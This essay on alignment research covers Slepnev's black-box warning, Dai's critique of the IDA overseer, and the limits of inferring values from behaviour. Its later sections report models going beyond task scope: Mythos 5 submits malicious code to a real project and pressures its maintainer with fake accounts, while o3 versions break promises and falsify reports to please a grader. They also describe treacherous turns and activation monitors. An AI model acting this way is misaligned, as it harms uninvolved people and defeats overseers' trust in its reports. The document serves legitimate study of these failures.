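# "Beware of black boxes in AI alignment research": Vladimir Slepnev's warning and Wei Dai's critique of the human overseer

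## The post, the prize behind it, and the proposal it was later set against

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people want, including future systems more capable than the people in charge of them. Proposals often depend on a component that nobody knows how to specify, such as "human values" or good judgment. Such a component is a black box, meaning that people can observe its outputs but do not understand its inner workings. In early 2018 Vladimir Slepnev, a long-standing contributor to the forum LessWrong under the name cousin_it, published a short post, *Beware of black boxes in AI alignment research*, warning researchers against relying on such components.

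Wei Dai, a computer engineer who in 1998 proposed b-money, a forerunner of Bitcoin, made a related criticism of iterated distillation and amplification (IDA). IDA trains AI by repeatedly letting a human work with copies of the current model and then training a new model to imitate the result. It comes from Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who worked at OpenAI when Slepnev's post appeared. In separate posts and comments, Dai argued that IDA hides unsolved problems inside its overseer, the human whose judgments train the AI. Slepnev's post mentions neither IDA nor an overseer, but both arguments concern how far a safety proposal can rely on something nobody understands.

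### The AI Alignment Prize

Slepnev wrote the post as a by-product of judging the AI Alignment Prize, which he ran with Christiano and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz. The prize paid for technical, philosophical or strategic ideas that entrants had posted publicly. The first round ran from 3 November to 31 December 2017. Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano (2018) announced the results on 15 January 2018, reporting more than 40 entries and naming six winners, who shared $15,000 instead of the planned $5,000. Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) won the first prize of $5,000 for classifying the ways that pursuing a proxy can fail to serve the real goal. The other five winners received $2,000 each.

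Most of the winners had addressed a narrow question, such as which decision theories a given kind of training would produce. John Maxwell had offered a broader proposal for a friendly AI. The organisers were not fans of the proposal overall but found the philosophical ideas around it intriguing.

Slepnev also emailed entrants a great deal of feedback and found that most of it was the same advice with small variations. The post condenses that advice. It appeared after the second round opened on 15 January 2018 and no later than 9 February, when another LessWrong post linked to it.

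That second round closed on 1 April with 37 entries, and Mowshowitz and Slepnev named five winners, who again shared $15,000. For the third round, from 15 April to 30 June, they reported 12 participants and gave $10,000 to two winners. The fourth round, from 15 July to 31 December, drew 10 entries, according to Slepnev's *Announcement* of the results. The organisers paid out $20,000, the largest sum of any round, and then closed the prize because participation kept dropping. Christiano funded the last three rounds, including a final-round award of $2,500 to Dai, a persistent critic of IDA, for two posts on AI safety.

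### What Slepnev wrote

The post has four short paragraphs and a closing remark in brackets. Slepnev explains in the first paragraph where the advice came from, and in the second he compares alignment research to building a bridge across a river. The builders stand on one bank with materials they understand and know how to make things from, such as mathematics, physics and computer science.

In the third paragraph, Slepnev places desire, empathy, comprehension and respect on the far bank. People imagine that they understand these too, but nobody knows how they work inside. They would be very useful for building the bridge, but the builders can reach them only by finishing it. Suppose an entrant proposes an AI that first works out what people want and then respects their wishes. The entrant is treating respect as a ready-made part, but it is a block from the far bank, because getting a machine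 to respect anyone's wishes is much of what alignment research has to explain.

The fourth paragraph considers whether machine learning could remove the need to understand the blocks. Developers could train a neural network to give the outputs that "human values" would give, whatever produces those outputs in people. Slepnev thinks people should not bet their future on such a behavioural imitation, even if it passes many tests, and names three ideas in support.

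- An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often very slightly, so that a trained system misjudges it. A system can do well on ordinary inputs and still fail badly on these.
- A treacherous turn happens when an AI behaves well while it is weak and stops once it has the power to get its way. Tests during the weak period would not catch it.
- A nonsentient upload is a computer copy of a person that talks and acts like the original but feels nothing. Here even a perfect match in behaviour would leave out something important.

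Slepnev concludes that researchers need to know how the original black box works, so that their version behaves similarly and does so "based on the right reasons".

The post is brief, and its argument depends almost entirely on the three ideas. Slepnev does not work through any of them. Bridge builders trust steel without knowing everything about it, but he does not say how much AI builders would need to understand about a component before trusting it.

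### The essay from 2008

In the bracketed remark, Slepnev says that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, made the point "more eloquently a decade ago". In *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky attacked the hope of building AI without understanding intelligence. The essay opens with a conversation in which a man admires neural networks because they solve problems and nobody knows how. Yudkowsky answers that ignorance is a fact about a person's state of mind, so it cannot make the networks work better. The man then suggests duplicating the brain neuron by neuron. Yudkowsky replies that it is hard to build a flying machine if all one knows about flight is that birds somehow do it, whereas a designer with a concept of aerodynamic lift can see how something unlike a bird might fly.

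Yudkowsky then lists five plans with the same flaw. One is to buy a computer that matches the brain's operations per second and run the most advanced neural network algorithms on it. Another is to wait for the internet to become complex enough for intelligence to emerge. The others are to fill a computer with common-sense facts, copy a scanned brain, or evolve an AI with enormous computing power. Yudkowsky concedes that the last two would work eventually, but objects to the thinking behind all five. People mistake their own ignorance for positive knowledge that intelligence is impenetrable, and then hope to succeed without the knowledge that could justify the hope. Yudkowsky compares them to alchemists, who memorised things to do with acid and complained about how hard it was to make the Philosopher's Stone.

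The economist Robin Hanson, who was debating Yudkowsky at the time, replied that some systems may be just a mass of details, and that mastering such a system requires mastering its details. Yudkowsky answered that whether compact insights exist is a separate question from whether people can find them in reasonable time. Hanson's objection also bears on Slepnev's post. If human values are mostly detail, with no equivalent of aerodynamic lift to discover, understanding them from the inside could be very slow.

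Slepnev calls the two arguments the same, but Yudkowsky's black box is intelligence, while Slepnev's is values and the attitudes people would like an AI to have. The difference matters because part of the older essay now looks wrong. Developers built highly capable AI without first understanding intelligence, using neural networks and large amounts of computing power, which is close to the first plan on Yudkowsky's list. But Yudkowsky had also told the man that even if such a method worked, nobody could predict a good outcome from it. The success of neural networks doesn't refute that claim, which is the one Slepnev applies to imitations of human values.

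The lack of understanding has also lasted. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, quotes Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who in 2024 thought it "quite accurate to say we don't understand how neural networks work". The website accompanies a book that Yudkowsky wrote with Nate Soares, so it is partisan. But it also cites the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who acknowledged something similar in 2024 and 2025 and had no obvious reason to help Yudkowsky's case.

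### How iterated distillation and amplification works

Christiano devised IDA for questions that are too hard for one person to answer or check. If developers train a model to imitate a person's answers, they can expect it to do about as well as that person. IDA tries to go further by giving the person help from the model itself. Call the human H and the current model A(n). Each round has two steps:

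1. **Amplification.** H takes a hard question, splits it into smaller ones, gives each to a copy of A(n), and combines the replies into an answer.
2. **Distillation.** Developers collect many such questions and joint answers, and train a faster model, A(n+1), to give the same answers directly.

H then works with copies of A(n+1), and the loop repeats. In symbols, A(n+1) = Distill(Amplify(H, A(n))). Christiano also considered versions in which H and the copies score the new model's answers instead of supplying answers for it to imitate.

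Suppose a family wants to know which of two flats to rent, and A(0) is a weak model that can add up bills and read a bus timetable. H asks one copy of A(0) what each flat would cost per year, a second how long the journeys to work would take, and a third how far away the schools are. H weighs the replies and picks a flat. After many such cases, developers train A(1) to name the better flat straight away. In the next round, H takes on the harder question of whether the family should move to another city. One of the smaller questions is which flat the family would rent there, and a copy of A(1) can answer it in one step. H's answers about moving become training data for A(2). The family is the user, the party for whom the finished AI works. H is the overseer, and the two need not be the same people.

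The gain compounds quickly. If H always asks three smaller questions and each new model imitates perfectly, an answer from A(1) replaces one consultation by H, an answer from A(2) replaces four, and an answer from A(3) replaces 13. An answer from A(10) replaces 29,524, although H works only briefly on each question.

If the imitation were always perfect and the loop never ended, the weak starting model would no longer matter. The result would be a human who can consult copies of that human, who can consult further copies, and so on. Christiano calls this ideal limit HCH, a recursive acronym for "humans consulting HCH". Nobody could build it, but it gives critics and defenders something definite to argue about. If HCH would answer a question badly, better training alone will not make IDA answer it well.

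Christiano's argument for safety resembles a proof by induction. The first model is weak and tries to help. If A(n) tries to help, then H working with several copies of A(n) should also be trying to help, and should know enough to supervise a new model that is only learning to match them. If training preserves the disposition to help, A(n+1) will also try to help, and the process can repeat.

Each of those two conditions depends on a black box. Amplification depends on H, who has to split questions sensibly, notice when a reply is wrong, and make a sound final judgment. Developers can record everything H asks and answers, but nobody can write down how H decides. Distillation depends on the trained model, A(n), which may match the joint answers on every training question for reasons its developers cannot see. Any fault it picks up can spread, because copies of A(n) help produce the training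 data for A(n+1).

Slepnev's fourth paragraph closely fits the trained model, A(n), which is a behavioural imitation, although it imitates a human with helpers and not "human values" as such. Dai's objections are mostly about H, the human overseer, the black box that would remain even if the training were perfect.

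## A learned imitation of human values

Spelled out step by step, Slepnev's argument against relying on a learned imitation of human values runs roughly like this:

1. Nobody knows how human values work inside, so developers can judge an imitation only by comparing its outputs with people's.
2. Developers can make that comparison in a limited number of situations, and a powerful AI will meet many others.
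3. Two systems can give the same outputs in every tested situation for different reasons, and then behave differently elsewhere.
4. If the AI is powerful, one bad failure outside the tests could be impossible to undo.
5. So passing tests is not enough, and developers need to know why the imitation behaves as it does.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise. The post's conclusion is stronger than the fifth line, because Slepnev wants researchers to understand the original black box, meaning values as they work in people. That doesn't follow from these premises alone, since someone might learn enough about the copy to trust it without a theory of the original.

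### What the three supports show

An adversarial example that fools an image classifier usually causes only one wrong label. A learned model of values is more vulnerable because an AI would use it to choose among plans, and searching for the plan with the highest score tends to find plans that the model scores too highly.

Suppose the imitation scores plans exactly as people would, except for one plan in a million that it rates far too highly. A test on a thousand random plans would miss the fault 99.9% of the time. But an AI that compares ten million plans in ordinary use, with no attacker involved, will come across about ten of the overrated ones and pick one of them, because nothing else scores as well.

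More testing would make that fault easier to find, but it would not expose a treacherous turn, because the AI behaves well for as long as it is weak enough to test. The two systems in the third premise would then differ in just the situations that nobody can safely test. But a treacherous turn requires an AI that already has the wrong goals and can tell when it is strong enough to act on them. Slepnev gives no reason to expect that training on human judgments would produce such an AI.

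The nonsentient upload always behaves as the original person would, so it does not support the third premise. If people replaced themselves with such copies, every conversation would go on as before, but nobody would be there to enjoy it. That would be a terrible mistake about what to copy. But an AI that only has to choose good plans for people may not need to feel anything, so this case gives the weakest support of the three for Slepnev's purpose.

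### Why behaviour does not settle what a person values

A theorem from the same period is a better reason to study the original. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) examines inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers what a person wants from what they do. Most such programs assume that people choose well, apart from random slips. But people also make systematic mistakes, so the program has to infer their wants and their mistakes together.

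Armstrong and Mindermann use three objects to describe a person. The policy, π, is what the person does in each situation. The reward function, R, gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1 that represents how much the person wants it. The planner, p, turns a reward function into a policy, and it contains all of the person's rationality, biases and confusion. A planner and a reward function explain the person's behaviour if p(R) = π.

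According to the theorem, for any policy π and any reward function R, some planner produces π from R. One such planner ignores R and always produces π. Behaviour therefore does not rule out any reward function.

Take someone who is offered a slice of cake and accepts it. At least three explanations fit.

| The person | How the planner chooses | Reward for taking the cake | Reward for leaving it | Result |
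|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes cake and chooses rationally | Highest reward | 1 | 0 | Takes it |
| Dislikes cake and is anti-rational | Lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Takes it |
| Is indifferent and acts on reflex | Ignores rewards | 0 | 0 | Takes it |

An AI that wants to help would buy more cake for the first person and hide it from the second. It has no reason to do either for the third. Watching for longer doesn't reveal which of the three the AI is dealing with. If the person turns down a biscuit the next day, all three explanations still fit if the refusal has a reward of 1, a reward of −1, or no reward and another reflex behind it, respectively. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows the whole policy from the start, so further watching would add nothing.

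They measure the possible harm as regret, the difference between the best result available under a reward function and the result the AI gets. Using an earlier theorem by Everitt and colleagues, they show that whatever the AI does, its regret is at least half of the worst possible under some reward function consistent with the person's behaviour.

Choosing the simplest explanation does not establish that someone likes cake. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the policy, so no pair can be much shorter than the policy itself. The reflex explanation is the policy plus a few short instructions, so its length is close to the minimum. A realistic account, which separates a person's tastes from their biases, needs more information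 and is longer. Reversing the sign of both the planner and the rewards turns any explanation into its opposite and adds almost nothing to the length.

Program length depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the realistic account is shortest. The results about simplicity are therefore semi-formal and apply to "reasonable" languages.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the program needs normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what people want or how they go wrong that can't be learned from observation. People seem to share many of these, since they often agree about when someone is being irrational. It might help to assume that people who call a cake delicious usually mean it. But the remark is also behaviour, and an anti-rational cake-hater would make it too, so it is evidence only for an observer who has already made the assumption.

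The theorem still allows a network to copy the policy perfectly and take the cake whenever the person would. But if developers want the AI to do better than the person, or to act in a situation the person has never faced, it has to keep the values and drop the mistakes, and the record of behaviour doesn't distinguish the two. This gives Slepnev's stronger conclusion some of the support it lacked. Developers do need to know something about the original, although a few sound assumptions might be enough without a full theory.

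### Replies to the post

Readers of *Beware of black boxes in AI alignment research* raised two main objections in the comments. One came from a commenter who had written a long software design for a friendly AI and who defended top-down design. A software architect starts with a vague idea of the whole, divides it into vague components, and makes each one more precise until there is working code. Every component is unspecified early on, so the commenter did not think pointing this out was an interesting criticism. Better criticisms would be that the design would fail even if all its parts worked, that nobody could make some component secure, or that some component is at least as hard to build as the whole system. The commenter considered it progress to divide an impossible problem into several extremely difficult ones.

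Slepnev answered that software was a poor model for alignment research. He recalled the programmer Ron Jeffries, who struggled for weeks to write a Sudoku solver using a fashionable development method because he didn't know the standard search technique. Slepnev preferred the model of fundamental science, where people come to understand things step by step. He suggested asking contestants to make a small advance in understanding instead of trying to solve all of alignment at once. The commenter was not persuaded, and argued that a scientist who never thinks like an engineer may do basic research that turns out not to be useful, while someone who works backwards from the goal can see which discoveries would matter.

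Slepnev and the commenter disagreed less than it seems. One criticism the commenter lists, that a component is at least as hard to build as the whole system, resembles Slepnev's complaint about blocks from the far bank. But the commenter did not think this criticism necessarily rules out a design. A competent architect proposes a component believing it is at least a little easier to build than the whole, so a critic's disagreement is a reason to discuss that component further. For the component "human values", Armstrong and Mindermann's result supports Slepnev, at least against anyone who expects more data on human behaviour to make it easier to build.

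The same commenter also had an answer to the treacherous turn. If an imitation agreed exactly with people about which worlds are valuable, an AI guided by it might still seize control of civilisation, but it would take it in the direction people wanted anyway. This is correct if the match is exact, and if people value staying in charge, a perfect imitation would count against seizing control in the first place. But developers could not confirm an exact match with any set of tests.

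The second objection concerned what developers could prove about black boxes if they accepted using them. One reader pointed out that people will almost certainly need machine learning to model things they cannot understand, possibly including their own values. There may be no theory of values that a person could write down and follow. Hanson had told Yudkowsky something similar. Perhaps developers could instead prove things about the training method, and so know that the model had learned what they wanted without knowing everything it had learned.

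Another reader agreed, and distinguished black boxes whose behaviour people have good grounds to predict from those they can hardly reason about at all. On this reading, Slepnev and Yudkowsky were attacking only the second kind, such as "a model of human preferences" put into a design with no further explanation. A model trained by a scheme such as HCH, the ideal limit of amplification, would belong to the first kind, provided the arguments for the scheme are strong.

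Slepnev replied that this was possible but very hard, and that any progress would be welcome. This was a concession, because in the post he asks for an understanding of how the box works inside.

A route planner can come with a guarantee even if part of it is a black box. A neural network might propose a route by a process nobody can follow, while a short program checks that every road on it exists and adds up the distances, so nobody has to trust the network about the roads. Human values have no such checker, and HCH doesn't provide one, since it relies throughout on human judgment, which is another black box.

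### Models that pass tests for the wrong reasons

Adversarial examples were already familiar in 2018, but treacherous turns and nonsentient uploads were still thought experiments. Researchers can now test the third premise on large models that developers have trained to behave acceptably. These models are not quite imitations of human values in Slepnev's sense, but developers judge them the same way, by their outputs.

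In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research organisation, ran hacking exercises against a simulated network with Claude Mythos 5, a model made by Anthropic. The model had internet access, and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the exercise in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst run it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

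Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, then replayed the incident with simulated tools. On long tasks, the model works from a summary of its work so far. The researchers edited that summary to include up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. From the same starting point, they either let the model continue or asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

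After an average of about four edits, most of Mythos 5's answers described the attack as harmful and out of scope. But even with all 16 edits in place, it still attacked in every run the researchers observed. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. A developer who had tested the model's values by asking it questions would have judged them good.

Järviniemi and colleagues think the model was engaging in a kind of motivated reasoning. When they asked it whether the maintainer was real, it often gave bad arguments that the maintainer was not. For instance, it took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, though a human who used such an assistant would have the same file. The researchers identified 15 types of clearly invalid justification, all of which supported the conclusion that would let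 the model carry on. They suspect that training favoured completing tasks, but they had no access to the training details and describe their evidence as indirect. If they are right, this was not a treacherous turn, because the model was not waiting for anything.

Mythos 5 was the worst case, but six of the seven models in the replays frequently attacked in situations where they said real people would be harmed. The finding depends partly on the question asked. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between the models' answers and their actions was clear in just three models.

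In a separate evaluation with 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and six other models in 8% or fewer. The rate for Anthropic's later models was 1% or less, but they were also much more likely to suspect that they were in an alignment test. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in its written reasoning in only 2% of runs. The researchers therefore could not tell whether the newer models had better dispositions or were better at recognising tests. GPT-6 Astra's score is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of runs it correctly noted in its reasoning that the results from its tools were fabricated.

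The incident involved bad conduct alongside good answers, but even good conduct may have a bad reason behind it, a possibility that Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's attempts, and training strengthens whatever scored well. The model might learn to do what its developers intend, or whatever it believes the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, observers cannot tell them apart from outside.

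Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI separated what the grader rewards from what OpenAI's leadership wants by changing a model's beliefs about both. They trained two copies of the model on invented documents such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task at any cost and a leadership that wanted honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. Both copies then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool in a coding task that they could finish only by using it. If each copy does what it was taught the grader rewards, the model is following the grader.

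They applied this to intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 model, from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded task completion, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. The figures for an early version were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78 during training. The pattern was similar in a second task, in which the model could succeed by falsifying reports.

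Someone who saw only the 9% would conclude that the late version was fairly honest. The result is good evidence that this kind of training can produce the wrong reasons Slepnev worried about, although the models had not yet had safety training. The method is also imperfect. Højmark and colleagues first tried it on three models trained to please a known party. It usually identified the right party, but for a model trained to please users, it slightly favoured the grader on three of four sets of tasks. In a broader measurement based on coding style, preference for the grader clearly rose on some tasks, but the evidence for a rise was weak on others.

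The experiment also complicates Slepnev's conclusion. The researchers learned something about why the model kept its promises by changing one belief and observing what happened, without looking inside the model. But they had to suspect the grader first, and such an experiment can only compare reasons that somebody has thought of.

### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers try to read a model's reasons from its activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it works. Some of the results are encouraging. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor reading the activations of Claude Opus 4.8 detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading.

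Probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations, showed that Claude Fable 5 represented tasks that were easy to cheat on differently from other tasks, and the difference grew during training. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward. This result matters most because it suggests that the model was using the representation.

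The limits of such tools are harder to determine. Researchers often test them by training a model to have a hidden quirk and checking whether the tool helps an investigator find it. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) instead measures whether a second AI predicts a model's behaviour better with a tool than without one. It cautions that results on artificial quirks can depend heavily on how researchers implant the quirks, and may not carry over to behaviour that arises naturally.

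*Pando* (2026) also points out that a tool for examining a model's internals may get credit for finding hidden information that an investigator could have learned just by questioning the model. Its experiments therefore give models a hidden rule for making decisions and vary how they learn to explain themselves, to separate what the tool finds from what the model would have disclosed anyway. This distinction matters because Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5's explanations were least reliable when it had the most to explain.

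Even a good probe needs labelled examples of what it is meant to detect. Researchers can produce them for grader awareness, because they know what a grader is and can write tasks with and without one. The labels for respect, or for human values as a whole, would have to come from people's judgments about how the model behaves. A probe trained on those labels would inherit any mistakes in them, and researchers would again need assumptions about which judgments to trust.

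## Splitting tasks into small pieces: does the overseer's know-how survive?

IDA also relies on human judgment, because an overseer splits the questions and weighs the answers in every round. A harmful enough input might mislead the overseer or turn them against the project. Christiano planned to prevent this by showing the overseer only small, common questions. In 2018 Dai objected that this would remove much of what makes a person worth consulting.

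### Why Christiano wanted small questions

In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano imagines many copies of one cooperative person solving problems together by exchanging text. The copies are corrigible, which here means they are honest, follow instructions and help each other notice mistakes. If a copy misbehaves by chance, perhaps on one day in a million, the group can cope, because a large group is very unlikely to contain two such copies at once. But some inputs, which Christiano calls attacks, might make every copy misbehave. If a clever argument persuades one copy to sabotage the project, it will persuade every other copy that reads it.

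Christiano's defence is security amplification, which means combining corrigible agents into a group that is harder to attack than any of its members. Suppose questions can be split until they reach some minimum level of complexity. If that level is lower than the complexity of the simplest attack on one person, the group can split any question complex enough to hide an attack into pieces too simple to contain one, and nobody has to read the whole question. Developers could then build groups out of groups, until no attack that anyone could realistically produce would work.

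Christiano offers a measure of complexity based on a hypothetical person who thinks up questions at random, half of the time by taking a piece of another random question. If μ(Q) is the probability that this produces question Q, then k(Q) = −log μ(Q), so common questions are simple and rare ones are complex. "When did this happen?" is common because it could be a piece of many questions, such as one about the causes of the Great Depression or one about the effects of the Spanish flu. If every question splits into 16 pieces, a piece is simpler than the question it came from, its parent, as long as nobody who saw the piece could guess the parent with a probability above 1 in 32. Christiano expected someone to find a better definition.

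Small questions are also easier to test. One person writing a question every 30 seconds for a working year produces about 200,000, so ten people produce two million. Christiano guessed that a little deliberate searching would find attacks 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling. Developers could therefore check the equivalent of 100 million random questions. Christiano felt fairly safe relying on a set of that size, but unsafe with one of 10³⁰ questions.

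This defence reduces what the system can do. In an example that Christiano credits to Dai, someone who speaks French and English can translate a sentence without being able to explain how. Splitting the sentence among people who never see all of it makes the translation worse. After enough rounds of splitting, the system may lose all ability in French and only be able to recommend a dictionary. Christiano proposed to go on splitting anyway, and accepted an "impoverished overseer" who could answer only the billion most common questions. He hoped that enough copies of this overseer could still solve hard problems, and could learn the missing skills from dictionaries, experts and other outside sources.

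### What the pieces leave out

Dai's reply, *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018), applies the translation example to corrigibility. Splitting a request well takes skill, because the overseer has to work out what the user means and then choose smaller tasks that help the user and leave the user in control. Dai's attempt to describe this skill was roughly that a person builds a model of the user from the available information and general knowledge of people, interprets the request in that light, and looks for an action that balances the request, the user's values and the need to keep the user in control.

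People can't observe most of this know-how in themselves. Like a translator's knowledge, it may consist of connections in the brain that respond only to the kind of input that formed them, such as a whole request with its background. An overseer who sees only a fragment can't apply it. Someone who reads three words of a sentence can't tell that the sentence is ambiguous, and will take the words literally. Showing the overseer the whole request would let them use what they know, but it would also bring back the risk of attack.

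Dai then saw two problems with Christiano's idea of learning the missing skills from outside. The restricted agents would do little beyond carrying out literal instructions, so it was unclear why they would learn these skills better than ordinary machine learning. The people they learned from would also be as vulnerable as the overseer. If the AI consulted them in large chunks, it might corrupt them and then learn from the corrupted people, but if it used small chunks, it would miss what they knew. Dai concluded that corrigibility can't be learned safely, or at least that it wasn't clear how.

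Later progress supports part of this. Large language models now handle ambiguous requests well, and they learned to do this through ordinary machine learning on enormous amounts of connected text. Dai suspected this approach would work better, but Christiano had wanted to avoid it for safety reasons, which the models' fluency does not address.

### An AI that hacks a bank

In the comments, Dai gave the example of a user who asks an AI to make some money. The AI hacks into the user's bank undetected, because it doesn't know that the user would think this wrong. Dai counted this as a failure of corrigibility, and thought such failures would be hard to avoid if the overseer could not use ordinary knowledge of people.

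Christiano called it a failure of competence. In his view the AI would be incorrigible if it hid the hack because it knew that the user would otherwise correct it, or if it weakened the usual ways for people to find out what it was doing. An AI has to do something active to fail in these ways, so Christiano thought them easier to rule out than ignorance. He described a goal in three steps:

1. Reliably avoid incorrigible behaviour.
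2. Find out whether, and in what sense, this creates a "basin of attraction" towards good outcomes.
3. Make the AI competent enough to be inside the basin.

The basin is a metaphor for self-correction. An AI that starts out roughly corrigible helps people notice and repair its faults, so it moves closer to what they want, as a ball rolls to the bottom of a bowl. Christiano thought that a competent AI could probably avoid hacking the bank, and that such a mistake would not be nearly bad enough to knock it out of the basin. Dai's concerns applied mostly to the third step.

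William Saunders, who later worked on alignment at OpenAI, suggested separating two kinds of corrigibility. An AI has intent corrigibility if it never deliberately works towards outcomes that people would reject, and consequence corrigibility if its actions leave people in control. According to Saunders, IDA needs to guarantee intent corrigibility even in the worst case, but the claim for consequence corrigibility is only that IDA performs well on average. An overseer restricted to small questions might provide intent corrigibility but lack the competence for consequence corrigibility, while an overseer with more information might have the opposite problem. Saunders did not know whether some compromise would provide enough of both.

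Saunders classified the bank example as a failure of intent, because the AI had formed a rough model of the user's morals, pursued it too hard, and failed to ask questions. To illustrate a failure of consequences, he changed the story so that the user approves of the hack as long as it doesn't lead to prison, and the AI underestimates the police. So even with the new terms, Saunders and Christiano classified Dai's example differently.

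Christiano eventually called the post a reasonable response to his published account of corrigibility and "a reasonable but not decisive objection" to his current plan. He hoped to find a small set of basic reasoning skills that would never lead to incorrigible behaviour. He did not expect these skills to be enough to understand users well at first, but hoped that this understanding would improve as more copies worked together. Dai had taken corrigibility to include understanding a user about as well as a person does, and he added a note to the post saying that he and Christiano had used the word differently.

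The difference in wording does not remove the problem, because splitting a task can also produce incorrigible behaviour in Christiano's narrower sense. In *Universality and security amplification*, the overseer asks "What does the user want?", receives a description of the user's values, and then asks which behaviour best fits them. Both questions look harmless, but the second leaves out that the values are a guess, which the user may want to correct. An agent working backwards from the goal might therefore decide to stop the user from interfering. Christiano's remedy was to put the missing condition into every question, so that an agent looks for the fastest way to make toast corrigibly, not just the fastest way to make toast. He also admitted that he didn't know exactly what the overseer should do to stay corrigible.

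The bank example also assumes the AI acts from ignorance. Claude Mythos 5 attacked even in replays where it usually described the attack as harmful, so a better understanding of what people object to would not have been enough to stop it.

### Training the overseer in advance

Saunders thought that preparation could make up for some of what the overseer loses by working on small questions. The overseer can see only a little information while working, but can learn a great deal beforehand. AI safety researchers could write a manual on how requests go wrong when people split them, train the overseer to use it, and look for questions that still cause mistakes. They would do all of this in normal conditions, where people can use their full judgment.

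Dai asked what the person would then add. If the instructions are complete enough for someone to follow on tiny inputs without any intuitive understanding of people, the overseer is a "human transistor" and programmers could run the instructions on a computer. Christiano largely accepted this. Explicit instructions might work but be far too slow, and IDA could then train a fast approximation of them. He gave this version of the plan about a 50% chance if IDA worked at all. He also thought people could do more with small inputs than any hand-written program could.

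To find out what the work would be like, Dai asked Christiano to split up the task of understanding a 20-word sentence saying that some of the unruly children in someone's class "couldn't sit still for more than a few seconds at a time". Christiano's method tries all 19 ways to split the sentence in two. For each split, separate agents list the plausible meanings of the two halves, and others judge how plausible each combination is. The method then splits each half in the same way. It finds the obvious reading, that certain children in the class could not sit still. Dai had chosen the sentence because it has a second, less obvious meaning, and Christiano was not sure the method would find it without a very large search through examples of how people use such phrases.

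The method is also indirect, since a neural network can learn to translate straight from pairs of translated sentences. Dai pointed out that the intermediate skills, in this case applying linguistics, may be harder for a model to learn than translation itself. Predicting a property of a molecule could raise the same problem if one of the smaller tasks were to simulate quantum mechanics. Christiano agreed that the smaller tasks must not be much harder to learn than the original, and called this a general restriction on IDA. He thought the system could use a rule that worked without anyone knowing why, as long as there was a separate argument that the rule was safe. But such a rule would be a black box in the part of the scheme that was supposed to be open to inspection.

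### Yudkowsky's doubts about the trained model

Yudkowsky's objections to IDA were mostly about distillation. In July 2018 the LessWrong contributor zhukeepa published *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, a description of Christiano's plans that Christiano had no major disagreements with. In the discussion that followed, Yudkowsky argued that training a model to do something produces a model that mostly does it but has "weird squiggles", inputs that look ordinary but make the model fail, as adversarial examples do. He did not think any realistic amount of computing power would remove them, and he expected a system searching for unusual plans to keep running into them.

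Yudkowsky expected corrigibility to be especially hard to learn, because he thought that almost any effective way of thinking leads away from deference. He compared a corrigible superintelligence to one that sincerely believes 51 is prime. Such a mind may be possible, but 51 is 3 times 17, so everything else it learned about arithmetic would count against the belief. If developers trained a model on examples of how people would act if 51 were prime, the belief would be very unlikely to last as the model became more intelligent.

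He also had an objection close to Dai's. Christiano wanted people, or models trained to resemble groups of people, to check a line of reasoning one step at a time. But much human intelligence isn't verbal. A person who could talk through a game of Go but couldn't improve by playing would lack part of what makes people generally intelligent, and no one could tell what was missing from a record of their spoken reasoning.

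Christiano replied that he didn't need an exact copy. Developers would keep training the model on the strange inputs the system actually produced, which would reduce ordinary mistakes. They would only have to rule out failures that nobody could recover from, and the model could avoid those by a wide margin. Another commenter doubted that ruling out such failures was a separate, limited task. An AI that helped prevent a nuclear war would make many small decisions, and if its errors all had the same cause, they could add up to a catastrophe even if none of them looked dangerous.

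To find dangerous failures, Christiano wanted the overseer and its copies to search repeatedly for an input that would make the new model misbehave. A search that misses such an input 10% of the time is much better than a model that misbehaves 10% of the time, and three independent searches would all miss the input only once in a thousand. But the searches may not be independent. If the searchers don't recognise some kind of bad behaviour, they will miss it every time. Dai's argument gives a reason to expect such gaps in an overseer who has lost most of their intuitive knowledge of people.

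Christiano thought there was more than a one-in-three chance that alignment methods would keep working without constant new effort as AI grew more powerful. He took Yudkowsky to be more than 90% confident that they would not.

### Experiments with people

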